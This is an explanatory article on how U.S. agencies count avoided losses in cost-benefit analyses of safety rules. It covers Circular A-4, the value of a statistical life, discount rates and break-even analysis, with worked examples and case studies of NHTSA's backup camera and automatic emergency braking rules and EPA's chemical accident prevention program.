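# Counting avoided losses in cost-benefit analysis of mandatory safety rules

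## How a safety rule's costs and avoided losses are compared

In a regulatory impact analysis, a government agency sets out the costs and benefits it expects from a rule. For a mandatory safety rule, such as a requirement that chemical plants inspect their tanks, the costs are mostly compliance costs, meaning the money and staff time that firms spend to meet the requirement. The benefits are mostly avoided losses, meaning harm that would have happened without the rule and does not happen with it. Firms can calculate compliance costs from invoices and payrolls, but the agency has to estimate avoided losses because they never occur. Its conclusion often depends on which losses it included and how it valued them. Governments have used this approach for cars, factories, air pollution and reactors for decades, and the same question of how to count avoided losses now arises for laws on frontier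 AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### Who requires the analysis

In the United States, Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, gives federal agencies a general duty to assess the costs and benefits of their significant rules. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews the assessments. An agency must do a full analysis when it expects a rule to affect the economy by $100 million or more in any one year, or to materially harm a sector, jobs, public health or several other things listed in a White House question-and-answer sheet. In February 2025, Executive Order 14215 extended OIRA's review to independent commissions such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose analyses OIRA had not previously reviewed.

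The 1993 order requires an agency to make a "reasoned determination" that a rule's benefits "justify" its costs, a looser test than the one in President Reagan's 1981 order, which said "outweigh". The 1993 order also counts effects that nobody can quantify if they are "essential to consider", a phrase that OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) quotes from it. Congress can set a different test. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* points out that the Clean Air Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency to set air standards without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of better health, so the impact analysis is separate from the legal decision. The Department of Transportation (DOT) set its own requirements in a rule issued in April 2026, which National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* summarises. DOT's agencies must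 either do a cost-benefit analysis or explain why the expected impact or the safety need makes one unnecessary. They may still adopt a rule that fails the comparison if they say why.

A negative result gives opponents an argument against the rule and makes OIRA's review harder to get through, but it does not by itself block the rule.

OIRA reads the analyses against Circular A-4, OMB's guidance on how to write them. Which version applies in 2026 takes a little untangling. OMB issued the circular on September 17, 2003; in the cover memorandum OMB (2003) presented it as a refinement of a "best practices" paper from 1996. Twenty years later, under President Biden, OMB published a 91-page draft revision, which Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*, compared with the old text section by section, and it issued the final version on November 9, 2023. That version lasted little more than a year. Section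 6(b) of Executive Order 14192, printed in the Federal Register (2025), told the director of OMB to revoke it and to reinstate the text of 2003. The White House list of OMB memoranda shows that he did so in memorandum M-25-15 of February 12, 2025, and as of July 2026 the list contained no later memorandum on the circular. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, also describes a return to the 2003 version. The 2003 text is therefore the one in force. (The same executive order requires agencies to find ten regulations to repeal for each new one and caps the total cost of new rules, a budget that records only costs.)

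Both versions share much of the method. An agency explains why a rule is needed, usually by naming a market failure, such as a risk that a plant imposes on neighbours who have no say in it. It sets out alternatives, estimates the benefits and costs of each against a world without the rule, and describes in words whatever it cannot quantify. The 2003 text directs agencies to focus on effects on citizens and residents of the United States and to report effects abroad separately. An agency that repeals a rule must do the same analysis, counting the losses the rule would have avoided as forgone benefits.

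Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, doubts that the circular's wording is what limits the analyses. OMB received almost 4,500 comments on its 2023 draft, but only 185 were unique and substantive. Few of the comments she read addressed the data, training and time that analysts would need to apply the guidance.

### The formula, and one example

The arithmetic at the centre of a safety analysis is short:

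annual avoided loss = Σ (baseline events per year × effectiveness × loss per event)

The sum covers each category of loss, such as deaths, damaged property and evacuations. Baseline events are the accidents that would happen each year without the rule. Effectiveness is the share of the baseline loss that the rule prevents, and it can differ between categories. For example, a better alarm system may prevent most of the deaths in a fire without reducing the damage to the building.

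A hypothetical industry has 20 accidents a year, each of which costs $10 million in deaths, injuries and damaged property. A proposed rule would prevent a quarter of them and cost firms $60 million a year. Preventing five accidents would avoid 20 × 0.25 × $10 million = $50 million in losses a year. The rule fails the cost-benefit test because its costs exceed the avoided losses by $10 million a year.

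Now suppose the agency notices that the $10 million leaves out another $4 million per accident in evacuation, emergency response and lost output. Including it raises the loss per accident to $14 million and the avoided loss to 20 × 0.25 × $14 million = $70 million. The rule then passes by $10 million, though neither the rule nor the industry has changed.

The order also asks agencies to choose the alternative with the greatest net benefit (benefits minus costs), so a rule that passes may still not be the best choice. If a lighter version of the rule prevented 15% of accidents for $25 million, it would avoid $42 million in losses, for a net benefit of $17 million, compared with $10 million for the full version. In the 2023 circular, OMB warned against ranking rules by the ratio of benefits to costs, partly because relabeling a negative benefit as a cost changes the ratio but not the difference.

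### The baseline

The baseline is what would happen without the rule, including precautions that firms would take anyway. Analysts can easily get it wrong by using last year's accident count, which does not reflect the precautions firms would take after that year.

If firms in the example were already adopting precautions of their own, different from those in the rule, accidents would fall to 16 a year even without the rule. The rule would still prevent a quarter of the remaining accidents and still cost $60 million. It would avoid losses of 16 × 0.25 × $14 million = $56 million, so its cost would again exceed the losses avoided.

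In the second case, a fifth of the plants have already installed exactly what the rule requires. The rule would then prevent four further accidents instead of five, so the avoided losses again come to $56 million. But those plants have nothing left to buy, so the rule's cost also falls by a fifth, to $48 million, and the rule passes because the avoided losses exceed its cost. An agency that credits firms with voluntary precautions has to find out what those precautions are and, where they overlap with the rule, subtract them from both the costs and the avoided losses.

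Firms sometimes comply early because they see a rule coming. If the agency includes that early compliance in the baseline, the rule seems to do little. Leaving it out means attributing to the rule steps that some firms might have taken for other reasons. Robinson recommends that agencies show such effects separately, along with those of anything Congress had already required, so that readers can see what the agency's own decision adds.

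### Putting a price on a death

For most safety rules, the largest single number is the value of a statistical life (VSL). It is based on how much people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, not on the worth of a particular person. These amounts are added up over enough people to prevent one death on average. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to lower their own risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

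The U.S. Department of Transportation (DOT) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses that use 2025 as their base year. The figure comes from *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose current values took effect on March 20, 2026. The method goes back to *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), which set the value at $9.1 million for a base year of 2012. The value has risen 56% since then because prices and real incomes have risen, not because DOT has changed its view of how people trade money against risk. DOT values injuries as fractions of the same figure, from 0.3% for a minor injury to 59.3% for a critical one.

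In the example, the $10 million cost of an accident could include $7.1 million for half an expected death and $2.9 million for injuries and property damage. Half an expected death means that, on average, one in two such accidents kills somebody.

Agencies do not all use the same value for preventing a death, and the value can depend on who is at risk. The Consumer Product Safety Commission drew up guidance that set the value for children at twice the value for adults. The commission's Federal Register notice on the guidance (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had told the commission that there was "no sound rationale" for the approach.

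### Discounting

Costs and avoided losses often fall in different years, so agencies convert them to present values using a discount rate, the annual percentage by which they mark down future amounts. Under the 2003 circular, agencies show results at both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate roughly represents how households trade present for future consumption, and the 7% rate roughly represents the return on private investment. Preventing a $100 million loss 30 years from now is worth about $41 million today at 3% and about $13 million at 7%.

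If a rule costs $60 million each year and avoids $70 million in losses in the same years, the discount rate doesn't affect whether the avoided losses exceed the costs. The rate matters when firms pay up front. Suppose the rule instead requires equipment that costs $893 million and lasts 20 years. At 3%, that is equivalent to $60 million a year, which is still less than the $70 million in avoided losses. At 7%, it is equivalent to about $84 million a year, which is more. An agency that reports both rates would have to report that the rule passes at 3% and fails at 7%.

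The 2023 revision would have lowered the default discount rate. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that OMB proposed 1.7% and settled on 2.0%, at which the $100 million above would be worth about $55 million. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2023) supported the draft's lower rate because a high one puts "a thumb on the scale" against rules whose benefits come late and whose costs come early. Cordes, one of the draft's eight peer reviewers, agreed that 7% was too high as a default but thought 1.7% was falsely precise. The 1.7% figure also rested partly on years when central banks had deliberately held interest rates down. He suggested about 3%, with a range from 2% to 4% or 5%. His objection to 1.7% seems right, but Public Citizen is also right that a higher rate counts against a safety rule whose costs come before its benefits.

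### Which losses there are to count

An accident at a plant, a reactor or a bank causes several kinds of loss, and each needs its own source of figures.

| Loss | Where a figure could come from |
|---|---|
| Death | Expected deaths × VSL |
| Injury | A fraction of the VSL by severity, or treatment costs plus lost quality of life |
| Property | Repair bills, replacement costs, insurance claims |
| Interrupted business | Output lost, less whatever other firms or later shifts make up |
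| Emergency response | Hours and equipment of fire, police and medical crews |
| Evacuation | People moved × days away × the value of their time, plus lodging |
| Clean-up | Contractors' bills, treatment of soil and water |
| Psychological harm | Treatment costs, or surveys of what people would pay to avoid it |
| Industry-wide shutdown after an accident | Output lost at sites that had no accident |
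| Tail losses | Probability × size of a very large event |

The last row overlaps with the others because a catastrophe also kills people and destroys property. An analyst has to treat catastrophes as a separate class of event with its own frequency, rather than add them to the losses from an ordinary accident.

Many agency analyses lack adequate estimates of benefits and costs. In *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?*, Hahn and Dudley (2007) scored 74 analyses that the Environmental Protection Agency wrote under Presidents Reagan, Bush and Clinton. More than 70% contained no quantitative information on net benefits, which such analyses are meant to estimate. Robinson, who has worked on such analyses for over 40 years, finds similar gaps in OMB's annual reports to Congress. For many major rules, the analyses lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs,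 and some contain no quantitative estimate of benefits at all. She says it is unclear whether agencies lack the data, time, money or knowledge to produce these estimates, or are unwilling to produce numbers that might make their own government's policy look bad. Hahn and Dudley's sample is old and covers a single agency, so the 70% figure is not a reliable estimate of the current rate across the government.

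Neither source breaks the gaps down by category of loss, but the losses most likely to be omitted are those that nobody routinely records. Coroners, hospitals and insurers routinely produce figures on deaths, injuries and damaged property. Nobody routinely adds up the hours volunteer firefighters work, the cost of sheltering 3,000 people overnight in a school gymnasium, or the anxiety of living beside a plant that has exploded. An analyst who starts from accident reports will also miss the cost of shutting down other sites after an accident, because it appears in the accounts of firms that had no accident. One simple remedy Robinson proposes is to draw a diagram linking each requirement to all its possible effects before collecting any data, so that analysts omit an effect only by choice.

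Analyses miss tail losses for another reason. Suppose a disaster that costs $20 billion has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $100 million a year, compared with $280 million for all 20 ordinary accidents in the example. But there is about a 90% chance that 20 years of records contain no such disaster, in which case an agency that estimates its baseline from those records will put the loss at zero.

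### Break-even analysis

When an agency cannot put a figure on an important loss, it can turn the question round and calculate how large the loss would have to be for the rule to pay. This is break-even analysis, or threshold analysis in OMB's vocabulary. Dividing the cost by the number of events prevented gives the loss per event at which benefits equal costs:

break-even loss per event = annual cost ÷ (baseline events per year × effectiveness)

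For the invented rule, the break-even loss per accident is $60 million ÷ 5 = $12 million. An agency that had priced only the first $10 million would need to judge only whether evacuation, emergency response and lost output come to more than $2 million, which is much easier to be confident about than their total of $4 million. The same calculation works for any other term in the formula, such as the share of accidents the rule must prevent to break even. That share is 30% at $10 million per accident and a little over 21% at $14 million.

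Break-even analysis can also be applied to rare, very large losses, within limits. If a rule's costs exceed its counted benefits by $10 million a year and the disaster it is meant to prevent would cost $20 billion, the rule breaks even when it lowers the annual probability of disaster by 1 in 2,000. Where the baseline risk is 1 in 200, that means preventing one such disaster in ten. At a baseline of 1 in 20,000, even a rule that removed the risk entirely would fall short. If nobody knows which baseline is right, the calculation gives a threshold but can't show whether the rule meets it. The analysis narrows a disagreement about the rule to one number, the reduction in risk, but people may still disagree about that number.

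### Transfers and double counting

A transfer is a payment that moves money between parties without changing society's total resources, such as a fine or an insurance payout. Agencies report transfers separately from costs and benefits. If a fire destroys a $6 million warehouse and an insurer pays the owner $6 million, society has still lost $6 million, but the insurer bears the loss instead of the owner. An analyst who adds the insurance claim to the value of the warehouse counts the same loss twice.

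This treatment has critics, though their best examples come from outside safety regulation. The think tank Equitable Growth (2023) cites a 2019 proposal to restrict eligibility for food aid, which counted billions of dollars in cuts only as a transfer from recipients to the federal government and left the resulting hardship out of the main comparison. Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argue, in an essay excerpted in Speck's *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (2026), that the method gives no useful guidance on rules whose whole purpose is to move money. Their criticism is fair for a benefits programme but weaker for a rule against explosions, because an explosion destroys something no matter who pays for it. The question of who bears the loss remains, and an agency can report that alongside the main comparison.

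Double counting can be less obvious than in the warehouse example. The value of a statistical life (VSL) already includes what people would pay to keep their own future earnings, so an agency that adds a victim's lost wages counts them twice. House prices near a dangerous plant fall because buyers fear accidents, so adding that fall to the expected deaths and damage counts the same risk twice.

Lost output is the hardest loss to estimate correctly. When a damaged plant stops for a month, its rivals may run extra shifts and sell what it would have sold. The owner loses the revenue, but society loses only the output that nobody replaced, plus any extra cost of the substitutes. In the example, the rule breaks even at $12 million per accident and passes at $14 million. If more than $2 million of the added $4 million were sales that had moved to competitors, the rule would fail. An agency can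 therefore leave out some losses and overstate others in the same analysis, and the only way to find out is to check each category.

### How far the forecasts miss

All these numbers are forecasts, made before the rule takes effect. Researchers have gone back to compare some of them with what happened.

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compares forecast and actual costs for 28 rules, most of them on the environment or workplace safety. Forecasts of the total cost were too high for 14 of the rules and too low for only 3. These totals fit the common suspicion that industry, which supplies much of the data, exaggerates, but the forecasts of unit cost (the cost per plant or per ton of pollutant) fit it less well. For rules from the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, unit cost forecasts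 were often about right, and the wrong ones were too low about as often as too high. Unit cost forecasts were consistently too high only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits. Much of the error in the totals arose because the rules changed less than the agencies had expected. As Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson also inferred, a rule that reaches fewer plants or removes less pollution delivers less benefit, so an overestimate of cost does not prove that the rule was a better bargain than it looked.

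*Validating Regulatory Analysis*, OMB's 2005 report to Congress, compared forecasts for 47 rules with later estimates of what the rules did. It counted a forecast as accurate if it fell within about 25% of the later estimate. The forecast ratio of benefits to costs was accurate for 11 rules, too high for 22 and too low for 14.

Neither collection is a random sample, because follow-up studies exist for rules that somebody had a reason to study. The later estimate of benefits also needs its own baseline, since nobody can observe the accidents that would have happened without the rule. Researchers can check a forecast of $50 million against a later figure, but they have no forecast to check when the agency described a loss only in words. In the invented industry, a follow-up study could find the original $50 million exactly right without counting the missing $4 million per accident as an error.

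## Cars: backup cameras and automatic emergency braking

Road crashes are about the easiest harm to count. They happen every day, police and hospitals record most of them, and researchers can test a safety device before an agency requires it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of DOT that sets safety standards for new vehicles, had these advantages when it analyzed two rules. In 2014 it required backup cameras, although the benefits it could value in dollars were less than the cost. In 2024 it required automatic emergency braking, for which those benefits were many times the cost. It now proposes to delay the braking rule by two years.

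### What backup cameras would prevent

A backover is a crash in which a reversing vehicle hits someone outside it, often a small child whom the driver cannot see. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) puts the toll at 267 deaths and about 15,000 injuries a year. Cars and light trucks, which the rule covers, cause 210 of those deaths. NHTSA's main databases cover traffic crashes, but most backovers happen off public roads, in places such as driveways, so the agency had to add figures from a separate system for crashes outside traffic. An analyst who used only the traffic records could have missed most of the loss.

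To estimate effectiveness, NHTSA multiplied three numbers:

effectiveness = share of crashes a camera could help avoid × share in which it shows the victim × share in which the driver then stops in time

For the first number, researchers reviewed 50 backovers that NHTSA's investigators had studied in detail. They judged 76% avoidable with a 130-degree camera and 90% with a 180-degree one. The second number is 100%, because a camera always shows what is in its field of view. For the third, NHTSA tested drivers by putting an unexpected obstacle with a picture of a child on it in their way as they reversed. Without a camera, every driver hit an obstacle that popped up directly behind the car. With one, many still hit it, and the agency estimated that drivers would avoid 37% of the avoidable crashes. Multiplying the three numbers gives an effectiveness of 28% to 33%, limited mainly by how drivers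 respond.

At that rate, cameras would prevent 58 to 69 of the 210 deaths a year once every vehicle on the road has one, which NHTSA expected by about 2054. But carmakers were already fitting cameras, and the agency projected that 73% of new vehicles would have them by 2018 even without the rule. It therefore credited the rule with only the remaining 27% of vehicles, which meant preventing 13 to 15 deaths and 1,125 to 1,332 injuries a year.

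NHTSA's main estimate, in millions of 2010 dollars for each year's new vehicles, was:

| | At a 7% discount rate | At a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Monetised benefits | 265 | 344 |
| Costs | 546 | 546 |
| Shortfall | 281 | 202 |

Under other assumptions about cameras and screens, the shortfall ranged from $161 million to $315 million. The rule failed the comparison in every version.

The benefits included $206 million to $317 million for avoided deaths and injuries, $16 million to $24 million for avoided medical and similar costs, and $44 million to $57 million for avoided property damage. NHTSA gave no separate figure for traffic delay. It valued a statistical life at $9.1 million, following DOT's 2013 guidance. The rule's net cost was well above that, at $15.9 million to $26.3 million per "equivalent life", a measure that combines deaths and injuries by counting each injury as a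 fraction of a death.

The costs exceeded the benefits because every vehicle needs a camera and very few vehicles ever back over anyone. A full system cost $132 to $142, or $43 to $45 if the vehicle already had a suitable screen. The rule added cameras to about 4.3 million vehicles a year, or roughly 300,000 vehicles for each death prevented.

### The benefits without a price, and the law

NHTSA argued that a purely numerical comparison was not enough. It cited Executive Order 13563, which lets agencies consider equity, human dignity and fairness qualitatively, and gave four supporting reasons that its dollar figures did not fully capture.

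The first of NHTSA's four reasons was that the driver who kills a child is often the child's parent. This is also the most convincing reason, because the value of a statistical life was never meant to include the suffering of a parent who was at the wheel. The second was the age of the victims, since children under five account for 82 of the 210 deaths. NHTSA added that some studies value a child's life more highly than an adult's, though it described that research as still developing.

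The third reason was fairness to people who cannot easily protect themselves, including the elderly and people with disabilities. People aged 70 and over account for 61 of the 210 deaths, but there is little evidence on disability. In four years of crash data, NHTSA found one death of a person with impaired vision and two injuries to people in wheelchairs, plus 12 cases in which the records listed the victim only as "impaired". The agency's last reason was that cameras make parking easier.

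The agency did not have to rely on these reasons alone, because Congress had already required a rule. The Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act, which became law in February 2008, ordered the agency to expand what drivers can see behind them and to issue the rule by February 2011. DOT moved the deadline four times. In September 2013, according to Center for Effective Government's *White House Finalizes Long-Overdue Rule to Prevent Kids from Being Hurt*, public interest groups and two parents sued over the delay. NHTSA published the rule the following April. The agency wrote that the act required it to address backovers even if the monetised costs exceeded the benefits, and concluded that it could not exempt any type of vehicle the act covered.

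NHTSA still used cost-effectiveness estimates to help choose the device. Parking sensors can cost less per vehicle than cameras, but drivers who heard the warning often ignored it or paused and then kept reversing. Sensors would have cost $44.6 million to $94.1 million per equivalent life saved, more than twice as much as cameras. In 20 tests with extra mirrors, no driver used the mirror to avoid the obstacle. When a statute orders an agency to reduce a risk, the agency may have to issue a rule, but it can still use cost-effectiveness to decide what the rule requires.

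### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses sensors such as cameras and radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver has not. Most new cars already have some form of it. In the 2021 infrastructure law, Congress told DOT to set minimum performance standards for AEB. NHTSA did so in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which created Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127). According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. It must also start braking at speeds up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian, even where it cannot stop in time.

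NHTSA expected its automatic emergency braking standard to prevent at least 360 deaths and 24,000 injuries a year, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Finalizes Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate*. The agency put the cost at $354 million a year and the net benefits over the vehicles' lifetimes at $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion, as reported in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. If carmakers sell about 16 million vehicles a year, the number NHTSA assumed in 2014, the cost is about $22 per vehicle.

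Rear-end collisions also damage vehicles and delay traffic, but counting these losses doesn't change whether the automatic emergency braking rule passes a cost-benefit test. At DOT's current value of $14.2 million per statistical life, preventing the forecast 360 deaths a year is worth about $5.1 billion before discounting. Even with no value assigned to avoided injuries, property damage or delay, the rule would break even if it prevented 25 deaths a year, about 7% of the forecast. For the backup camera rule, avoided property damage made up about a sixth of the benefits, but total benefits were still less than costs.

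With a margin this wide, manufacturers have mostly attacked the standard's feasibility. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members include General Motors, Toyota, Volkswagen and Hyundai, says the 62 mph requirement is practically impossible to meet with available technology. Its president, John Bozzella, has said the standard will make vehicles more expensive and their braking erratic, and that companies may stop selling some models. NHTSA's November 2024 response to the industry's petitions for reconsideration granted some parts and clarified certain requirements but left the standard largely unchanged. The alliance sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month while DOT reviewed the rule.

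False braking can cause the kind of crash the rule is meant to prevent, so an analyst should subtract those crashes from the avoided losses. The complaints in Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* concern heavy trucks, which FMVSS 127 does not cover. Truckers described systems that braked for the shadow of an overpass or for a guardrail on a curve, and NHTSA has been investigating 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks. On NHTSA's figures for cars, false braking would have to cancel about 94% of the benefits before the rule failed a cost-benefit test. That seems unlikely, but SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* reports that the agency has now asked for evidence on whether unexpected braking is a safety risk.

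On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA finalizes the change. Some trade outlets reported the extension as settled, but FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* identifies the document as a notice of proposed rulemaking. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). NHTSA is also worried that manufacturers could not certify some vehicles by 2029 and would then be barred from selling them.

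Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The group also complained that DOT is meanwhile speeding up the approval of self-driving vehicles, which themselves rely on automatic braking (Perez 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

The 2024 estimates give a rough upper limit on the benefits lost to the delay. If the $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion applies to one year's new vehicles, which is how NHTSA presented the camera rule, a two-year delay would lose $11.6 billion to $14.5 billion. The loss would be smaller if manufacturers improve their systems before they have to. It would be smaller still if the alliance is right that they cannot meet the standard by 2029, because the rule would not prevent crashes if manufacturers could not comply. The test results partly support that objection. They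 also cast doubt on the $22 cost per vehicle, which is plausible for improving a system that a car already has but perhaps not for one that must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at 62 mph.

### Separating the rule from the market

Carmakers had begun fitting both backup cameras and automatic emergency braking before NHTSA required them. When the agency proposed the camera rule in 2010, it assumed that 19.8% of new vehicles would have cameras without a rule and put the cost at $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion a year. By 2014 the share was about 57%, and the expected annual cost had fallen to between $546 million and $620 million, mostly because fewer vehicles needed a camera added and partly because cameras had become cheaper.

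NHTSA then had to judge how much of that growth came from buyer demand rather than the expected rule. Companies had known since 2008 that a rule was coming, and they had a reason to act early because adding a camera during a redesign is cheaper than adding it later. But the agency thought buyer demand mattered more. Navigation screens had made cameras cheap to add, some companies were adding them outside the normal redesign cycle, and Honda had made them standard on 94% of its vehicles by 2013. Drivers were also buying kits to install themselves, which no regulation would have required.

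NHTSA could not be sure how much of the recent acceleration in camera adoption was due to the law and the rulemaking, so it ran a second baseline that attributed half of it to them. This lowered the share of vehicles that would have had cameras anyway from 73% to 59%. Benefits rose to between $398 million and $595 million, and costs to between $827 million and $924 million. At the 7% discount rate, benefits were about 48 cents per dollar of cost under either baseline, because the agency assumed that every camera prevents the same amount of harm. The choice of baseline therefore did not affect whether the rule's benefits exceeded its costs.

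The assumption is doubtful. Pickups were 16% of the vehicles on the road but were involved in 33% of the deaths. The rule would save more lives than NHTSA estimated if the vehicles still without cameras were mostly pickups, and fewer if they were mostly small cars. The agency said it had no data on whether vehicles with voluntary cameras were more or less risky than the rest.

Studies that look back face the same problem, because a technology's effect is much easier to measure than a rule's. In a 2015 study for NHTSA, Charles Kahane estimated that vehicle safety technologies had saved about 613,500 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, with seat belts contributing the most. He started from the deaths that occurred and used the agency's earlier estimates of each technology's effectiveness to work out how many more people would have died without it. His total deliberately includes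 equipment that companies fitted before a standard required it, and some that no standard ever required, so the number of lives saved by the rules must be smaller. The difference can be large, as in the forecasts for backup cameras, which NHTSA expected to save 58 to 69 lives a year while crediting the rule with only 13 to 15.

Early insurance data on backup cameras were discouraging. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body linked to the insurance industry, compared claims for Mazda and Mercedes-Benz models with and without cameras. It found no significant change for Mercedes. For Mazda, collision claims went up, although the most expensive injury claims fell. NHTSA replied that the data were preliminary, that backovers are rare, and that the Mercedes records did not show whether the car was in reverse. Those are good reasons not to infer much about deaths, but they are weaker reasons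 to discount the data on property damage, because the $44 million to $57 million that the agency counted for avoided damage should show up in collision claims.

To set a baseline for AEB and estimate what FMVSS 127 would add, an analyst needs to know how many crashes the voluntary systems already prevent and how many more a compliant system would. Counting equipped vehicles is not enough. Twenty carmakers pledged in 2016 to make AEB standard, and by the end of 2023 each had fitted it to at least 95% of its vehicles, so a count would show almost no benefit from the rule. However, the rule also sets how well the brakes must perform, and the tests of 2025 models suggest that many existing systems fall short.

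### How far unpriced benefits can carry a rule

To justify the camera rule, NHTSA's four unpriced reasons would together have to be worth at least as much as the rule's shortfall. With a 180-degree camera, the rule would prevent about six deaths of children under five each year. If preventing those deaths had to make up the whole shortfall, each death prevented would have to be worth $28 million to $54 million more than the standard value. Doubling the value for children, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission's guidance did, would add about $53 million a year, at most a third of the shortfall.

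Easier parking could cover more of the gap, though it sounds like the weakest of the four reasons. Spread over 4.3 million vehicles, the shortfall is $37 to $73 per vehicle. Many drivers would probably pay that for a camera they will use daily for years. But the makers of these vehicles had not expected buyers to pay for one, so the owners may value it less than average. If they valued it at $25 and the value for children were doubled, the rule would just break even in the most favourable version of NHTSA's estimate, before counting anything for the parents. In the least favourable version, it would still be about $150 million short.

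The argument for the camera rule is reasonable, but NHTSA's text doesn't establish it. The agency described the missing benefits without saying how large they had to be to justify the rule's cost. It had also relied on similar unpriced considerations in its 2010 proposal, when it thought a full system would cost $159 to $203 per vehicle. Because this reasoning stays the same whatever the cost, it isn't enough to show that the rule is worth it.

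An agency that wants to rely on unpriced benefits can at least publish the break-even amount and check each of its reasons against evidence, as the disability data made possible here. It should also give unpriced costs the same weight, so if it counts a parent's anguish without a dollar figure, it should also count the annoyance of drivers whose cars mistakenly brake for shadows.

The executive orders don't limit how large a shortfall an agency can justify by citing dignity or fairness. If backup cameras had cost ten times as much, NHTSA could have given the same four reasons. For the rule to be justified, easier parking would then have had to be worth about $1,200 per vehicle, or preventing each young child's death about $1 billion more than the standard value. Few people would accept either figure, but they can object to it only if the agency calculates it.

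## Chemical plants: one accident-prevention rule reviewed four times

NHTSA could test backup cameras by counting how often they kept drivers in a test car from hitting something, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has no comparable test for its rules against explosions and toxic leaks at chemical plants. The agency has a record of past accidents and dollar values for some of the damage, but no reliable estimate of how many accidents a new requirement would prevent. Since 2017 it has adopted a set of requirements, withdrawn most of them, restored and extended them, and proposed to withdraw most of them again, with a new analysis each time.

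The requirements belong to the Risk Management Program, which Congress ordered in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. Congress was thinking of disasters like the one at Bhopal, India, where a Union Carbide plant released about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate in 1984 and killed more than 3,700 people. The program covers any facility that holds more than a set quantity of a listed hazardous substance. The owner must work out what a worst-case release would do, plan for emergencies and file a summary with EPA. Most owners must also run a full prevention program. About 11,740 facilities have filed a summary, according to EPA's notice of its 2024 rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*. The largest group is 3,315 farm suppliers that mostly store ammonia. Another 1,502 facilities make chemicals, and 156 refine petroleum or make products from it.

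### Four decisions about the same requirements

The most expensive of the disputed requirements is the "safer technology and alternatives analysis", in which a plant's engineers look for ways to make a process less dangerous. For example, they might use less of a hazardous substance or replace it with a milder one. They also consider passive safeguards such as dikes and blast walls, which work without power or human action, as well as alarms and operating procedures.

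In January 2017 EPA required refineries, chemical makers and paper mills to do this analysis and to document whether inherently safer methods were practicable, but didn't require them to adopt any. The rule also required outside auditors and root-cause investigations after accidents. In December 2019, under President Trump, the agency withdrew most of the new prevention requirements.

In March 2024, under President Biden, EPA restored the safer-technology requirements and went further. It required some refineries and chemical plants to install at least one practicable passive safeguard, or something that protects people equally well. The requirement covers plants that have had an accident since their last hazard review or are within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant, and refineries that use hydrofluoric acid for alkylation. In February 2026, EPA proposed in *Accidental Release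 Prevention Requirements* (2026) to drop the safer-technology requirements for existing plants, along with much of the rest of the 2024 rule.

| Review | Annual cost or saving (3% discount rate) | Accident losses | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 amendments | Cost, reportedly above the priced benefits | $275 million a year priced; emergency response and environmental damage only described | Adopt the requirements |
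| 2019 rollback | Saving from removing most of the 2017 prevention requirements | $214 million a year priced | Similar local rules had not lowered accident rates, so enforce plant by plant |
| 2024 strengthening | Cost of $256.9 million | $540.2 million a year priced; lost output, house prices, catastrophes and others only described | Costs are "reasonable" given the expected benefits |
| 2026 proposal | Saving of $234.7–240.3 million | No dollar figure in the preamble's benefits summary | The requirements are a burden without data to support them |

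The loss figures for the two earlier reviews come from EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2022), written for the proposal that led to the 2024 rule. The comparison of costs and benefits for 2017 comes from *The EPA Shows It Can Do Better Regulatory Analysis. Will Biden Follow?* by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that objects to putting prices on lives. The center reports that EPA priced few benefits and found that they came to less than the cost. It doesn't say what share of accidents EPA assumed the 2017 rule would prevent, and without that share we can't work out how much of the $275 million total loss to count as a benefit.

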